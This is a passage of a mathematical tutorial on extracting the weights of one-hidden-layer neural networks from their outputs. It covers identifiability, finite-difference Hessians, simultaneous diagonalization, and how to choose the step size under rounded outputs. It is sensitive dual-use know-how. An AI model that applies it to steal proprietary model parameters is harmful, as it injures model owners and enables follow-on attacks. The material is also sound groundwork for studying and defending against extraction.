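# Recovering the weights of a one-hidden-layer neural network from its outputs by finite differences and tensor decomposition

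## What can an outsider query, and which parameters can the outputs determine?

A neural network is a function whose parameters are numbers that training adjusts so that the function performs a useful task. Companies often let outsiders use a trained network while keeping its parameters secret. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild the network, or a working substitute, from its outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) gives two motives for extraction: stealing a model that was expensive to train, and gathering information for later attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the model or testing whether a given record was in its training data.

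An outsider can use derivatives to extract the weights of a network with a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The outsider estimates derivatives of the output from its values at nearby inputs, then splits them into terms that each belong to one neuron.

### The network and the queries

The network takes a vector x of d numbers and computes

f(x) = a_1 g(w_1·x + b_1) + ... + a_m g(w_m·x + b_m).

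Each of the m terms is a hidden neuron. It multiplies each input by the matching entry of its weight vector w_j, sums the products to get the dot product w_j·x, and adds a bias b_j. It then applies the activation function g, a fixed function of one variable, and multiplies the result by an output weight a_j. A classic choice for g is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Many current networks use GELU or SiLU, which are also smooth, or ReLU, max(0, z), which has a corner at zero.

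A small example has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 3 tanh(2x_1 + x_2 − 1) − 2 tanh(x_1 − x_2 + 0.5).

Its weight vectors are (2, 1) and (1, −1), its biases are −1 and 0.5, and its output weights are 3 and −2. At the input (1, 0), the two activation functions receive 1 and 1.5. Since tanh(1) ≈ 0.76159 and tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.90515, the output is 3(0.76159) − 2(0.90515) ≈ 0.4745.

An outsider who submits the input (1, 0) receives only the output, 0.4745, and does not see the parameters, the derivatives or the values inside the neurons. A query is one such input together with its output. The method needs outputs at inputs a tiny distance apart, so the outsider must be able to choose the inputs, which is called active sampling. In passive sampling, the outsider only receives inputs drawn from some distribution, and two of them will rarely be that close. The method also needs the raw numerical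 output. If a service reported only whether f(x) is positive, it would return the same label at (1, 0) and at every input near it, and the outsider could not calculate a slope from those labels.

Raw outputs are rarely exact either. Rounding to three decimals introduces an error of up to 0.0005, as when 0.4745 becomes 0.474 or 0.475. Tau is the largest such error in any output.

Most work on the subject assumes that the outsider knows a good deal about the network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) attack ReLU networks. They assume the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can submit any input, and receives the complete output in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) make similar assumptions about a one-hidden-layer block inside a transformer,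 the type of network behind current language models. Their attacker also knows the activation function and which block is the target, and queries the block with internal vectors, not images or text.

Knowing g matters because a change in the weights can offset a change in g. The first neuron of the example applies tanh with weight vector (2, 1) and bias −1. An activation function equal to tanh(2z), with weight vector (1, 0.5) and bias −0.5, gives exactly the same outputs. An outsider who doesn't know g could not tell which description is right, however many queries they made. The number of neurons m matters less; it sets how many pieces the outsider should look for.

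### Recovering parameters and copying behaviour

Structural extraction recovers the target's parameters, up to changes that leave the function unchanged or that the method cannot detect. Functional extraction builds a copy that behaves like the target but may have different parameters. Carlini and colleagues call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set. Whether two models meet this definition can depend heavily on which inputs are in the set.

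Suppose that every input the outsider ever collects has x_2 = 0. Then the copy

3 tanh(2x_1 + 7x_2 − 1) − 2 tanh(x_1 + 4x_2 + 0.5)

matches the example network perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, although its weight vectors (2, 7) and (1, 4) point in quite different directions from the true ones. A single query at (1, 1) exposes it: the original outputs 1.97 and the copy 1.00. Real data behave somewhat like this. Jagielski and colleagues note that natural inputs tend to cluster near a low-dimensional part of the input space, which makes it much easier to match a model on such inputs than to match it everywhere. A high rate of agreement on a test set is therefore weak evidence about the weights.

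Accurate weight directions do not guarantee a usable copy of the network, a point *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) makes for classifiers. Directions alone leave out the biases, the output weights and often the signs.

### Parameters that give the same function

Even unlimited exact queries cannot determine a unique set of parameters, because different sets can produce the same function. The simplest case is swapping the two neurons in the example, which leaves the function unchanged because their numbering is only a label.

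Signs are ambiguous when g is odd, meaning that g(−z) = −g(z). Tanh is odd, so −2 tanh(x_1 − x_2 + 0.5) equals 2 tanh(−x_1 + x_2 − 0.5). Flipping the signs of any neuron's weight vector, bias and output weight together leaves f unchanged. With m neurons there are 2^m sign patterns and m! orders, so the two-neuron example has eight equivalent descriptions. GELU and SiLU are not odd, and their signs need separate treatment. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) classifies each as an even function plus a straight line.

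ReLU has a continuous ambiguity of scale. For any positive c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so multiplying w_j and b_j by c and dividing a_j by c leaves the outputs unchanged. The outputs therefore can't determine the length of a ReLU neuron's weight vector. Tanh doesn't have this ambiguity, since tanh(2z) is not a multiple of tanh(z). In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show that for nearly all ReLU architectures, the dimension of the family of functions is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each neuron's scale removes one degree of freedom. They also construct deep ReLU networks that have further continuous redundancy even though no neuron in them can be removed.

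Duplicate neurons do more damage. If two neurons share the same weight vector and bias, only the sum of their output weights affects f. One neuron with output weight 3 could equally be two copies with output weights 1 and 2, or 103 and −100. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists four conditions under which a tanh network has a redundant neuron:

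- a neuron has output weight zero;
- a neuron has a zero weight vector, so that it only adds a constant;
- two neurons have the same weight vector and bias;
- two neurons have weight vectors and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Merging or deleting such neurons, and moving the constants into a separate output bias, gives a smaller network with the same outputs. Parameters of this kind are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible ones, but training does not pick parameters at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour them. Near-duplicate neurons are also a problem in practice, because moving output weight from one to the other changes f so little that an error of size tau can hide the difference.

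Because of these ambiguities, each recovered neuron has to be paired with a true one before structural extraction can be scored. Hasan and Vassilev average the absolute cosine of the angle between the recovered and true directions in each pair, using the pairing that maximizes this average. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and sign.

### What complete knowledge of the function determines

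Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and neither meets any of the four conditions above, then they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. The example network therefore has no descriptions beyond the eight. A copy that has no redundant neurons and agrees with the network exactly on every input must also have the same parameters, up to order and sign. Functional and structural extraction differ only when the agreement is approximate or covers only some inputs.

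Other papers carry the result further. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) treats continuous-time feedback networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. A separate 1993 paper by Albertini and co-authors extends Sussmann's theorem to a broader class of activation functions. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, treats feed-forward tanh networks with any number of layers. Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

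The example shows the idea of that proof for one hidden layer. The function tanh has poles, points where it grows without bound, at ±πi/2, ±3πi/2 and so on. If we set x_2 = 0 and let x_1 take complex values, the neuron 3 tanh(2x_1 − 1) has a column of poles at real part 0.5 with spacing π/2, and the neuron −2 tanh(x_1 + 0.5) has a column at real part −0.5 with spacing π. The spacing of each column determines the size of the weight, and its real part determines the ratio of the bias to the weight. In deeper networks, poles from one layer accumulate around poles from another, and Fefferman and Markel use that pattern to identify the layers.

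Their theorem needs conditions that keep the columns apart. Weights and biases must be non-zero, the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights must not equal simple fractions. The example breaks the last condition, since its weights on x_1 have the ratio 2, yet Sussmann's theorem still covers it. So the proof uses the ratio condition, but the result doesn't need it, at least for one hidden layer. Fefferman and Markel also wished for weaker conditions.

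All of this assumes that f is known exactly at every input. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, object that a network with finitely many parameters should not need infinitely many samples. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of this in *Finite Probes Suffice*. Their result covers families of networks with q parameters whose output is analytic, roughly meaning that a power series describes it near every point, as with tanh or SiLU. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two networks in such a family that agree on those inputs agree everywhere. The example has eight parameters, so 17 exact queries determine its function, and Sussmann's theorem then determines its parameters up to order and sign. For ReLU, no finite list of queries fixed in advance can do this, because a network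 can always have a narrow bump between the chosen inputs that the queries miss.

The theorem does not give a way to compute the parameters from the 17 numbers, and it assumes those numbers are exact. Whether finitely many inexact queries suffice in practice depends on the procedure used to compute the parameters and how much it magnifies errors. The procedures discussed here use derivatives.

### Gradient, Hessian and tensor

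The gradient of f at a point is the list of slopes of f there, one for each input. At (1, 0) the example has gradient (2.16, 1.62), so a small step in x_1 raises the output by 2.16 times the step, and a small step in x_2 raises it by 1.62 times. An outsider can measure such slopes with finite differences, dividing the difference between the outputs at two nearby points by the distance between the points. The outputs at (1.01, 0) and (0.99, 0) are 0.4957 and 0.4525, and their difference divided by the distance 0.02 is 2.16.

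The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. Its entry in row 1, column 2 is the rate at which the slope in x_1 changes as x_2 moves. At (1, 0) the example has the Hessian

[−7.02 −4.49]
[−4.49 −1.26].

The Hessian above is a sum of two rank-one matrices, each multiplied by a number. Multiplying each entry of the vector (2, 1) by each entry of the same vector gives a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). This matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here (2, 1), so anyone who has the matrix can read off the direction of that vector. The same operation on (1, −1) gives rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The Hessian is −1.92 times the first matrix plus 0.65 times the second. Each hidden neuron contributes one of these rank-one terms, built from its own weight vector.

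A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a tensor of order 3 is a block of numbers with three. The third derivatives of f form such a tensor. The rank-one tensor built from the vector (2, 1) is a 2-by-2-by-2 block in which each entry is a product of three coordinates of the vector. One corner is 2·2·2 = 8, the opposite corner is 1·1·1 = 1, and the other entries are 4s and 2s. Tensor decomposition means writing a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one tensors as possible.

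The recovery method has three steps. First, the outsider estimates second or third derivatives at one or more inputs, using finite differences of the outputs. The outsider then separates the neurons by decomposing the estimated matrices or tensors into rank-one terms, each of which gives a weight direction. A single Hessian can be split into rank-one terms in many ways, so the outsider combines Hessians from several inputs or uses third derivatives. Finally, the outsider finds the lengths and signs of the weight vectors, the biases and the output weights. Fornasier and colleagues simplify the last step by studying networks in which every weight vector has length one and every output weight is 1. They find the signs and rough biases from further derivatives along the recovered directions, then adjust the biases until the copy's outputs fit the target's.

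## How do the derivatives of the output reveal the weights?

A hidden neuron depends on the input only through the single number w_j·x + b_j. When x_1 moves, that number changes at a rate equal to the first entry of w_j. By the chain rule, the slope of the neuron's term in x_1 is therefore a_j g'(w_j·x + b_j) times that entry. Each further differentiation replaces g' by the next derivative of g and brings out one more entry of w_j. Adding up the neurons gives

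∇^k f(x) = a_1 g^(k)(w_1·x + b_1) w_1^⊗k + ... + a_m g^(k)(w_m·x + b_m) w_m^⊗k.

Here ∇^k f(x) is the array of all k-th derivatives of f at x, and g^(k) is the k-th derivative of g. The symbol w^⊗k denotes the tensor product of k copies of w, which is the vector w for k = 1 and the matrix w w^T for k = 2. The input and the biases affect only the coefficients of these arrays, so derivatives at different inputs are different linear combinations of the same m arrays.

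The identity was known before it was used on neural networks. A ridge function is a function that depends on x only through one dot product. Pinkus's *Ridge Functions* traces the name to a 1975 paper by Logan and Shepp. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ridge functions. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2019) credits earlier work on such sums with the idea of using higher derivatives to find the directions.

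### Buhmann and Pinkus's method

*Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions* (Buhmann and Pinkus, 1999) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the one-variable functions are also unknown and may differ from term to term. With only one term, the direction is easy to find. If f(x) = g(2x_1 + x_2), the slope in x_1 is always twice the slope in x_2, whatever g is, and this ratio gives the direction (2, 1).

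For m terms they use derivatives of order 2m − 1 that mix two chosen directions. Take two neurons with weight vectors (2, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that at some input a_j g''' equals 1 for both. There are four third derivatives, depending on how many of the three differentiations are in x_2. With k of them in x_2, the derivative is

8·(1/2)^k + 1·(−1)^k,

which gives 9, 3, 3 and 0 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The numbers 1/2 and −1 are the unknowns of interest, since each is the second entry of a weight vector divided by its first. Buhmann and Pinkus find them as the zeros of a determinant whose first two rows hold the measured derivatives:

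det [9 3 3; 3 3 0; 1 z z²] = 18z² + 9z − 9 = 9(2z − 1)(z + 1).

The zeros, 1/2 and −1, are the correct ratios. Both measured rows are combinations of (1, 1/2, 1/4) and (1, −1, 1), so when z equals either ratio, the third row is a combination of the measured rows and the determinant is zero. With more than two inputs, one repeats the calculation for other pairs of directions. One can then match the ratios that belong to the same neuron by their multipliers, here 8 and 1, provided no two multipliers are equal.

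Buhmann and Pinkus had introduced this polynomial in *On a Recovery Problem* (1997), but in their 1999 paper they called the earlier theorem on networks "meaningless". They described the newer method as "rather more theoretical than practical". It is impractical because a network with 100 neurons would require 199th derivatives, which nobody could estimate from rounded outputs. Later methods use only second or third derivatives and get more equations in other ways, such as measuring at more inputs.

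### What gradients leave open

The gradient is the case k = 1, a weighted sum of the weight vectors. Gradients at different inputs are different sums of the same vectors, and together they determine the span of the weight vectors, meaning the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding them. Suppose a network has three inputs and the weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Every gradient then has a zero as its third entry, so the outsider learns that the network ignores x_3. But many other pairs, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have the same span, so the gradient vectors alone don't determine which pair the network uses. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) also notes that first derivatives give only this subspace when there is more than one neuron. The Hessian measures how the gradient changes from input to input, and that change contains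 more information.

The span is still useful when there are fewer neurons than inputs. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies estimate it first and then describe the network in coordinates within it, which reduces the problem to m inputs. In their scheme, a Hessian in m dimensions takes (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 queries. With 1,000 inputs and 20 neurons, that is 231 queries per Hessian, compared with 501,501 in the original coordinates. They also prove that an error in the estimated span adds to the later errors in the weight vectors rather than multiplying them. But the gradients must vary enough to fill the whole span. If every neuron were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and would give only one direction.

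### Why one Hessian is not enough

In the Hessian, the case k = 2, the matrix w_j w_j^T has the coefficient c_j = a_j g''(w_j·x + b_j). Take the weight vectors w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and suppose that at some input their coefficients are 2 and 1. The Hessian is then

H_a = 2 w_1w_1^T + w_2w_2^T =

[2.36 0.48]
[0.48 0.64].

The eigenvectors of H_a are not the weight vectors. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The leading eigenvector of H_a, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is about (0.968, 0.252), which lies 15 degrees from w_1 and 39 degrees from w_2. The other eigenvector, (−0.252, 0.968), doesn't match either weight vector. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always perpendicular, so they can match the weight vectors only if those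 are perpendicular too. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies raise this objection to principal Hessian directions, an older statistical method that takes the eigenvectors of an averaged Hessian.

No cleverer treatment of H_a alone would help, because the matrix has other splittings into two rank-one terms. To two decimals, for example,

H_a = 0.54 (0, 1)(0, 1)^T + 2.36 (1, 0.20)(1, 0.20)^T,

and a similar splitting exists with any other non-zero vector in place of (0, 1). Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, gives the general reason. If a matrix is a product U V^T with at least two columns in U and V, then applying the same rotation to both sets of columns leaves the product unchanged. The outsider can't tell which rotation is the true one.

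### Two Hessians and simultaneous diagonalization

Now let the outsider measure the Hessian at another input, where the same two neurons have coefficients 1 and 3:

H_b = w_1w_1^T + 3 w_2w_2^T =

[2.08 1.44]
[1.44 1.92].

On its own H_b is as ambiguous as H_a. But subtracting r times H_b from H_a gives

H_a − r H_b = (2 − r) w_1w_1^T + (1 − 3r) w_2w_2^T,

and for two values of r one neuron cancels. At r = 2 the first neuron disappears and leaves −5 w_2w_2^T, with rows (−1.8, −2.4) and (−2.4, −3.2), both multiples of (0.6, 0.8). At r = 1/3 the second neuron disappears and leaves a multiple of w_1w_1^T. The outsider doesn't know the four coefficients, but can find these values of r because a two-by-two matrix of rank one has determinant zero. The determinant of H_a − r H_b is 1.92r² − 4.48r + 1.28, which is zero only at r = 2 and r = 1/3.

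A single matrix product does the same job and also works for larger networks. The inverse of H_b has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.0833), and multiplying it by H_a gives

H_a H_b^(−1) =

[2 −1.25]
[0 1/3].

This matrix maps w_1 = (1, 0) to (2, 0), which is 2w_1, and maps w_2 = (0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.267), which is one third of w_2. The weight vectors are therefore its eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues, 2/1 and 1/3, are the ratios of the corresponding neuron's coefficients in the two Hessians. The eigenvectors don't have to be perpendicular because the matrix is not symmetric.

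For the general proof, suppose first that there are as many neurons as inputs. Put the weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and put the coefficients at the two inputs on the diagonals of D_a and D_b. Then H_a = W D_a W^T and H_b = W D_b W^T. If W and D_b have inverses, W^T cancels in the product:

H_a H_b^(−1) = W D_a W^T (W^T)^(−1) D_b^(−1) W^(−1) = W D_a D_b^(−1) W^(−1).

Multiplying both sides by W on the right gives (H_a H_b^(−1)) W = W D_a D_b^(−1). Column j of this equation is H_a H_b^(−1) w_j = r_j w_j, where r_j is the ratio of neuron j's two coefficients. So every weight vector w_j is an eigenvector, with eigenvalue r_j. If the ratios are all different, each eigenvalue has a single line of eigenvectors, so any correct eigenvector routine returns multiples of the weight vectors.

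The procedure is called simultaneous diagonalization because the same matrix W diagonalizes both Hessians. It is also called Jennrich's algorithm. According to Vijayaraghavan, Harshman first described it in 1970 and credited it to Jennrich.

The earlier tanh network shows the calculation on an actual function. Its Hessian at (1, 0) had coefficients −1.92 and 0.65. At (0, 0) the coefficients are 1.92 and 1.45, and the Hessian has rows (9.13, 2.38) and (2.38, 3.37). The first Hessian times the inverse of the second is approximately

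[−0.52 −0.97]
[−0.48 −0.03].

Its eigenvalues are −1 and 0.45, and its eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −1), the true weight vectors. The method works even though one output weight is negative, but it doesn't determine the length or sign of either vector. Doubling w_j and dividing its coefficients by four would leave both Hessians unchanged.

### Conditions on the weight vectors

The proof works only if the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. There can therefore be no more neurons than inputs. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, the Hessians have no inverse, but the outsider can first restrict them to the span of the weight vectors. Vijayaraghavan's version instead uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix on the part of the space where it is not zero.

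With too many neurons the procedure can fail without any warning. Add a third neuron with weight vector (0, 1) to the two in the worked example. Let the three coefficients be 2, 1 and 1 at one input, with weight vectors in the order (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1), and 1, 0 and 1 at another. The Hessians are then

[2.36 0.48]
[0.48 1.64]

and the identity matrix. The product has eigenvalues 2.6 and 1.4, with eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2), and none of the three weight vectors points in either direction. A Hessian from a third input offers a check. If the conditions hold, every pair of Hessians must give the same eigenvectors, and here other pairs would generally give different ones.

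Inverting the matrix also requires a non-zero coefficient for every neuron. The second derivative of tanh is zero at 0 and almost zero far from it, so a neuron's term in the Hessian can vanish or nearly vanish at some inputs. The second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the corner, so for ReLU networks the method has to start from something other than the Hessian.

### Distinct ratios

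If two neurons have the same ratio, every combination of their weight vectors is an eigenvector, and the calculation finds the plane that contains the two vectors but not the vectors themselves. For some activation functions this is unavoidable. With g(z) = z² the Hessian is the same at every input, so all the ratios equal 1. No other method could do better, because

x_1² + x_2² = ½(x_1 + x_2)² + ½(x_1 − x_2)²

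describes one function with two different sets of weight directions.

Buhmann and Pinkus proved that only polynomials allow this kind of exchange. If m continuous ridge functions with pairwise non-parallel directions sum to zero everywhere, each is a polynomial of degree at most m − 2. The equation above contains four ridge functions of degree 2, the highest degree the theorem allows for m = 4.

Tanh, GELU and SiLU are not polynomials, so equal ratios come from the choice of inputs. When two weight vectors are independent, the outsider can move x so that w_1·x changes while w_2·x stays fixed. This changes only the first coefficient, which makes the ratios unequal.

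Using more than two Hessians makes a lucky choice of inputs unnecessary. Stacking the Hessians from n inputs gives a d-by-d-by-n block. Each neuron contributes one rank-one term to the block, the outer product of w_j, w_j and the list of the neuron's n coefficients. *A Decomposition for 3-Way Arrays* (Leurgans, Ross and Abel, 1993) proved that such a block has a unique decomposition if two of the three sets of vectors are linearly independent and no two vectors in the third set are multiples of each other. For Hessians, these conditions hold if the weight vectors are linearly independent and no two neurons have proportional coefficient lists.

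Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, restates the algorithm under this condition, replacing H_a and H_b with two random weighted sums of all the Hessians. The ratios are then distinct with probability one as long as the full lists differ, even if two particular inputs give a tie.

Besides new inputs, third derivatives and additional outputs also provide new mixtures of the matrices w_jw_j^T. The third derivatives of f measure how the Hessian changes as x moves, and those changes are again weighted sums of these matrices. A network with several outputs has one Hessian per output, and all of them contain the same weight vectors. Hasan and Vassilev use this in their attack on transformer blocks. At a single input, neuron j has the same g'' in every output's Hessian, so the ratio of its coefficients in two of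 these Hessians equals the ratio of its two output weights.

### When two ratios nearly agree

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties matter because the outsider only has estimates of the Hessians. To see the effect, keep H_b as in the worked example and lower the coefficient of w_1w_1^T in H_a from 2 towards 1/3. The first neuron's ratio then approaches the second neuron's, which stays at 1/3. Suppose also that the outsider's estimate of H_a is too large by 0.01 in both off-diagonal entries and is otherwise exact. The recovered directions are then wrong by the following angles:

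| Gap between the ratios | Error in w_1 | Error in w_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.3° | 0.1° |
| 0.10 | 6° | 2° |
| 0.02 | 30° | 24° |
| 0.01 | 38° | 52° |

The measurement error is the same in every row, but the part of H_a H_b^(−1) that distinguishes one neuron from the other shrinks. If the ratios were equal, the exact product would be a multiple of the identity. Every vector would then be an eigenvector, and the measurement error alone would determine the recovered directions. When the gap between the ratios is large compared with the measurement error, the error in the directions is roughly proportional to the measurement error divided by the gap.

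Vijayaraghavan's error bound for the general algorithm also depends on the condition number of the weight vectors. This number is the factor by which a calculation with the vectors can magnify relative errors, and it is large when they are close to linearly dependent. The tolerable error in each entry of the block shrinks polynomially as this number grows, and it also shrinks as the coefficient lists of two neurons get closer to proportional. Random weighted sums keep the ratios apart with high probability, but only if the lists are not nearly proportional. *Super-Resolution Off the Grid* (2015) applies the algorithm to a signal-processing problem and states the same two requirements, well-conditioned vectors and well-separated eigenvalues.

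Because of this sensitivity, Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies avoid relying on the decomposition of any single matrix or tensor. They collect Hessians from many inputs and search their weighted sums for matrices of rank one. In the worked example, H_a − 2H_b and H_a − H_b/3 are two such matrices. Among the sums whose squared entries add up to at most 1, they look for the matrix with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the same total as its squared entries, so an eigenvalue can reach 1 in absolute value only if all the others are zero, which makes the matrix rank one. Their guarantee covers weight vectors that are nearly perpendicular. For other weight vectors, they first apply whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the vectors nearly perpendicular, and they look for a suitable whitening matrix among the same weighted sums.

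## How accurately can derivatives be measured from outputs alone?

Small errors in a Hessian can ruin the recovered directions, so the outsider needs to measure it accurately. The accuracy depends on the finite-difference formula, the distance h between neighbouring inputs, and the output error tau.

### The centred formulas

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The centred formula for the slope in input i is

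[f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i)] / (2h).

A diagonal entry of the Hessian needs the output at x as well:

H_ii ≈ [f(x + h e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h e_i)] / h².

A mixed entry uses the four corners of a small square around x:

Central differences with step size h approximate the Hessian entry H_ij of the network's output f at input x: H_ij ≈ [f(x + h e_i + h e_j) − f(x + h e_i − h e_j) − f(x − h e_i + h e_j) + f(x − h e_i − h e_j)] / (4h²).

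For the tanh network from before, at the input (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the outputs at (1.1, 0), (1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are 0.6576, 0.4745 and 0.2214. The estimate of the first diagonal entry is therefore (0.6576 − 0.9490 + 0.2214)/0.01 = −7.00, and the true value is −7.02. The outputs at the four corners give an estimate of −4.46 for the mixed entry, whose true value is −4.49.

The set of inputs that an estimate needs is its stencil. A full Hessian takes one query at x, two for each input and four for each pair of inputs, which adds up to

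1 + 2d + 4·d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1.

That is nine queries for the two-input example and 8,193 for d = 64, the input size of the transformer blocks that Hasan and Vassilev attack.

### One stencil for several outputs

If the network has several outputs, each query returns all of them, so the same 2d² + 1 queries give one Hessian per output. The outsider can then form any weighted sum of these Hessians without more queries. Hasan and Vassilev use 16 such sums, all computed from a single stencil of 8,193 queries. Measuring each sum with its own stencil would have taken 131,088.

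One stencil gives at most k linearly independent Hessians for a network with k outputs, so further weighted sums of the outputs add no information. A neuron whose g'' is zero at that input contributes to none of these Hessians. A weighted sum also combines the errors of the outputs, and in the worst case its error is tau times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

### Truncation and output error

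Even with exact outputs, the formulas are only approximate. By Taylor's theorem, f(x + h e_i) equals f(x) plus terms in h, h², h³ and so on, whose coefficients are the successive derivatives divided by 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on. Adding the expansions for +h and −h cancels the odd terms:

f(x + h e_i) + f(x − h e_i) − 2f(x) = h² f'' + (h⁴/12) f'''' + ...

The primes stand for derivatives with respect to input i. Dividing by h² leaves the second derivative plus a truncation error of about h²/12 times the fourth derivative. If the fourth derivative is at most M in absolute value near x, the truncation error is at most M h²/12.

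The outputs themselves may each be wrong by up to tau. The middle output counts twice, so the numerator may be wrong by 4 tau and the estimate by 4 tau/h². Reducing h therefore shrinks the first error and magnifies the second. The diagonal entry from the example, whose true value is −7.02, shows both effects:

| h | Estimate from exact outputs | Estimate from outputs rounded to four decimals |
|---|---|---|
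| 0.3 | −6.72 | −6.72 |
| 0.1 | −6.99 | −7.00 |
| 0.01 | −7.02 | −8.00 |
| 0.001 | −7.02 | −100 |

At h = 0.001 the true numerator is −0.000007, but four-decimal outputs can only produce multiples of 0.0001. Here they happen to give −0.0001, about fourteen times the true value.

*Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Mikulski and Uhl, 2026) describes the same trade-off for networks trained to solve physical equations. Plotted against h, the total error forms a V, because output error dominates when h is small and truncation error dominates when h is large.

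### The best step

The bottom of the V is easy to find for a diagonal entry. The total error is at most

M h²/12 + 4 tau/h².

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives M h/6 = 8 tau/h³, so the best step is

h = (48 tau/M)^(1/4).

At this step the two errors are equal, and together they come to 2 sqrt(tau M/3). For M = 1 the results are:

| Outputs | tau | Best h | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
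| 64-bit arithmetic | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00026 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 10⁻⁷ | 0.047 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| rounded to four decimals | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| rounded to two decimals | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The error in a second derivative grows with the square root of tau, so the derivative has only about half as many correct digits as the outputs. Rounding the outputs to four decimals gives an error of roughly 0.01, the value assumed in the calculation with nearly equal ratios. With 64-bit outputs, the ratios could be almost a million times closer together before they caused the same loss of accuracy.

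The first two rows understate the error because they include only the rounding of a final output near 1. A network's output comes from many additions and multiplications, each of which is rounded. *On the efficient computation of high-order derivatives for implicitly defined functions* (2009) warns that rounding error can be several orders of magnitude larger in a complicated calculation than in a simple one.

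Keeping the wrong step can make the outsider's estimates much less accurate. With four-decimal outputs and h = 0.01, output error alone could throw the derivative estimate off by as much as 2, which is 250 times the best error bound. In practice, Hasan and Vassilev had to raise h from 0.01 to 0.30 once they rounded the outputs to four decimals.

The best step for a mixed entry is half the best step for a diagonal entry. A mixed entry's truncation error is at most M h²/3 and its output error is at most tau/h². The sum of these bounds is smallest at h = (3 tau/M)^(1/4), where it equals 2 sqrt(tau M/3), the same as for a diagonal entry. Using a smaller step for mixed entries requires no extra queries, because the two kinds of entry share no inputs.

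### Finding the step without knowing M

In the example, the fourth derivative in x_1 is about 33 at (1, 0), so the best step for four-decimal outputs is about 0.09 and the error is about 0.05. The outsider doesn't know the fourth derivative and so can't calculate this step. Mikulski and Uhl found that the best step depends on the network and shifts during training, so they try many steps and compare the results with exact derivatives, which the outsider also lacks.

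A test that uses only outputs comes from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*. They combine nearby outputs so that only the derivative responsible for the truncation error survives, and compare the result with the output error. For a diagonal entry, one such ratio is

|f(x + 2h e_i) − 4f(x + h e_i) + 6f(x) − 4f(x − h e_i) + f(x − 2h e_i)| / (16 tau).

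The numerator is about h⁴ times the fourth derivative, and output errors can contribute at most 1 to the ratio. At the best step, h⁴M equals 48 tau, so the ratio is about 3. For first derivatives, Shi and colleagues accept any step with a ratio between 1.5 and 6. They increase h if the ratio is below this range and reduce h if it is above.

With the same limits and four-decimal outputs, the ratio in the example is 0.5 at h = 0.01, 4.9 at h = 0.1 and 541 at h = 0.3. The test accepts h = 0.1, which was also the most accurate step in the table of estimates. Each trial takes at most five queries, compared with 8,193 for a new stencil at each candidate step. The outsider must know tau, which is half a unit in the last decimal place for rounded outputs. For random noise, the outsider can estimate tau by repeating a query.

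The test can be misleading if the fourth derivative is close to zero at the chosen input. The ratio then stays low even for large steps, where higher-order derivatives may dominate the error. Trying several inputs and directions makes a misleading result less likely.

### Cheaper stencils

The count 2d² + 1 is not a minimum. Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, use the one-sided formula

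H_ij ≈ [f(x + h e_i + h e_j) − f(x + h e_i) − f(x + h e_j) + f(x)] / h².

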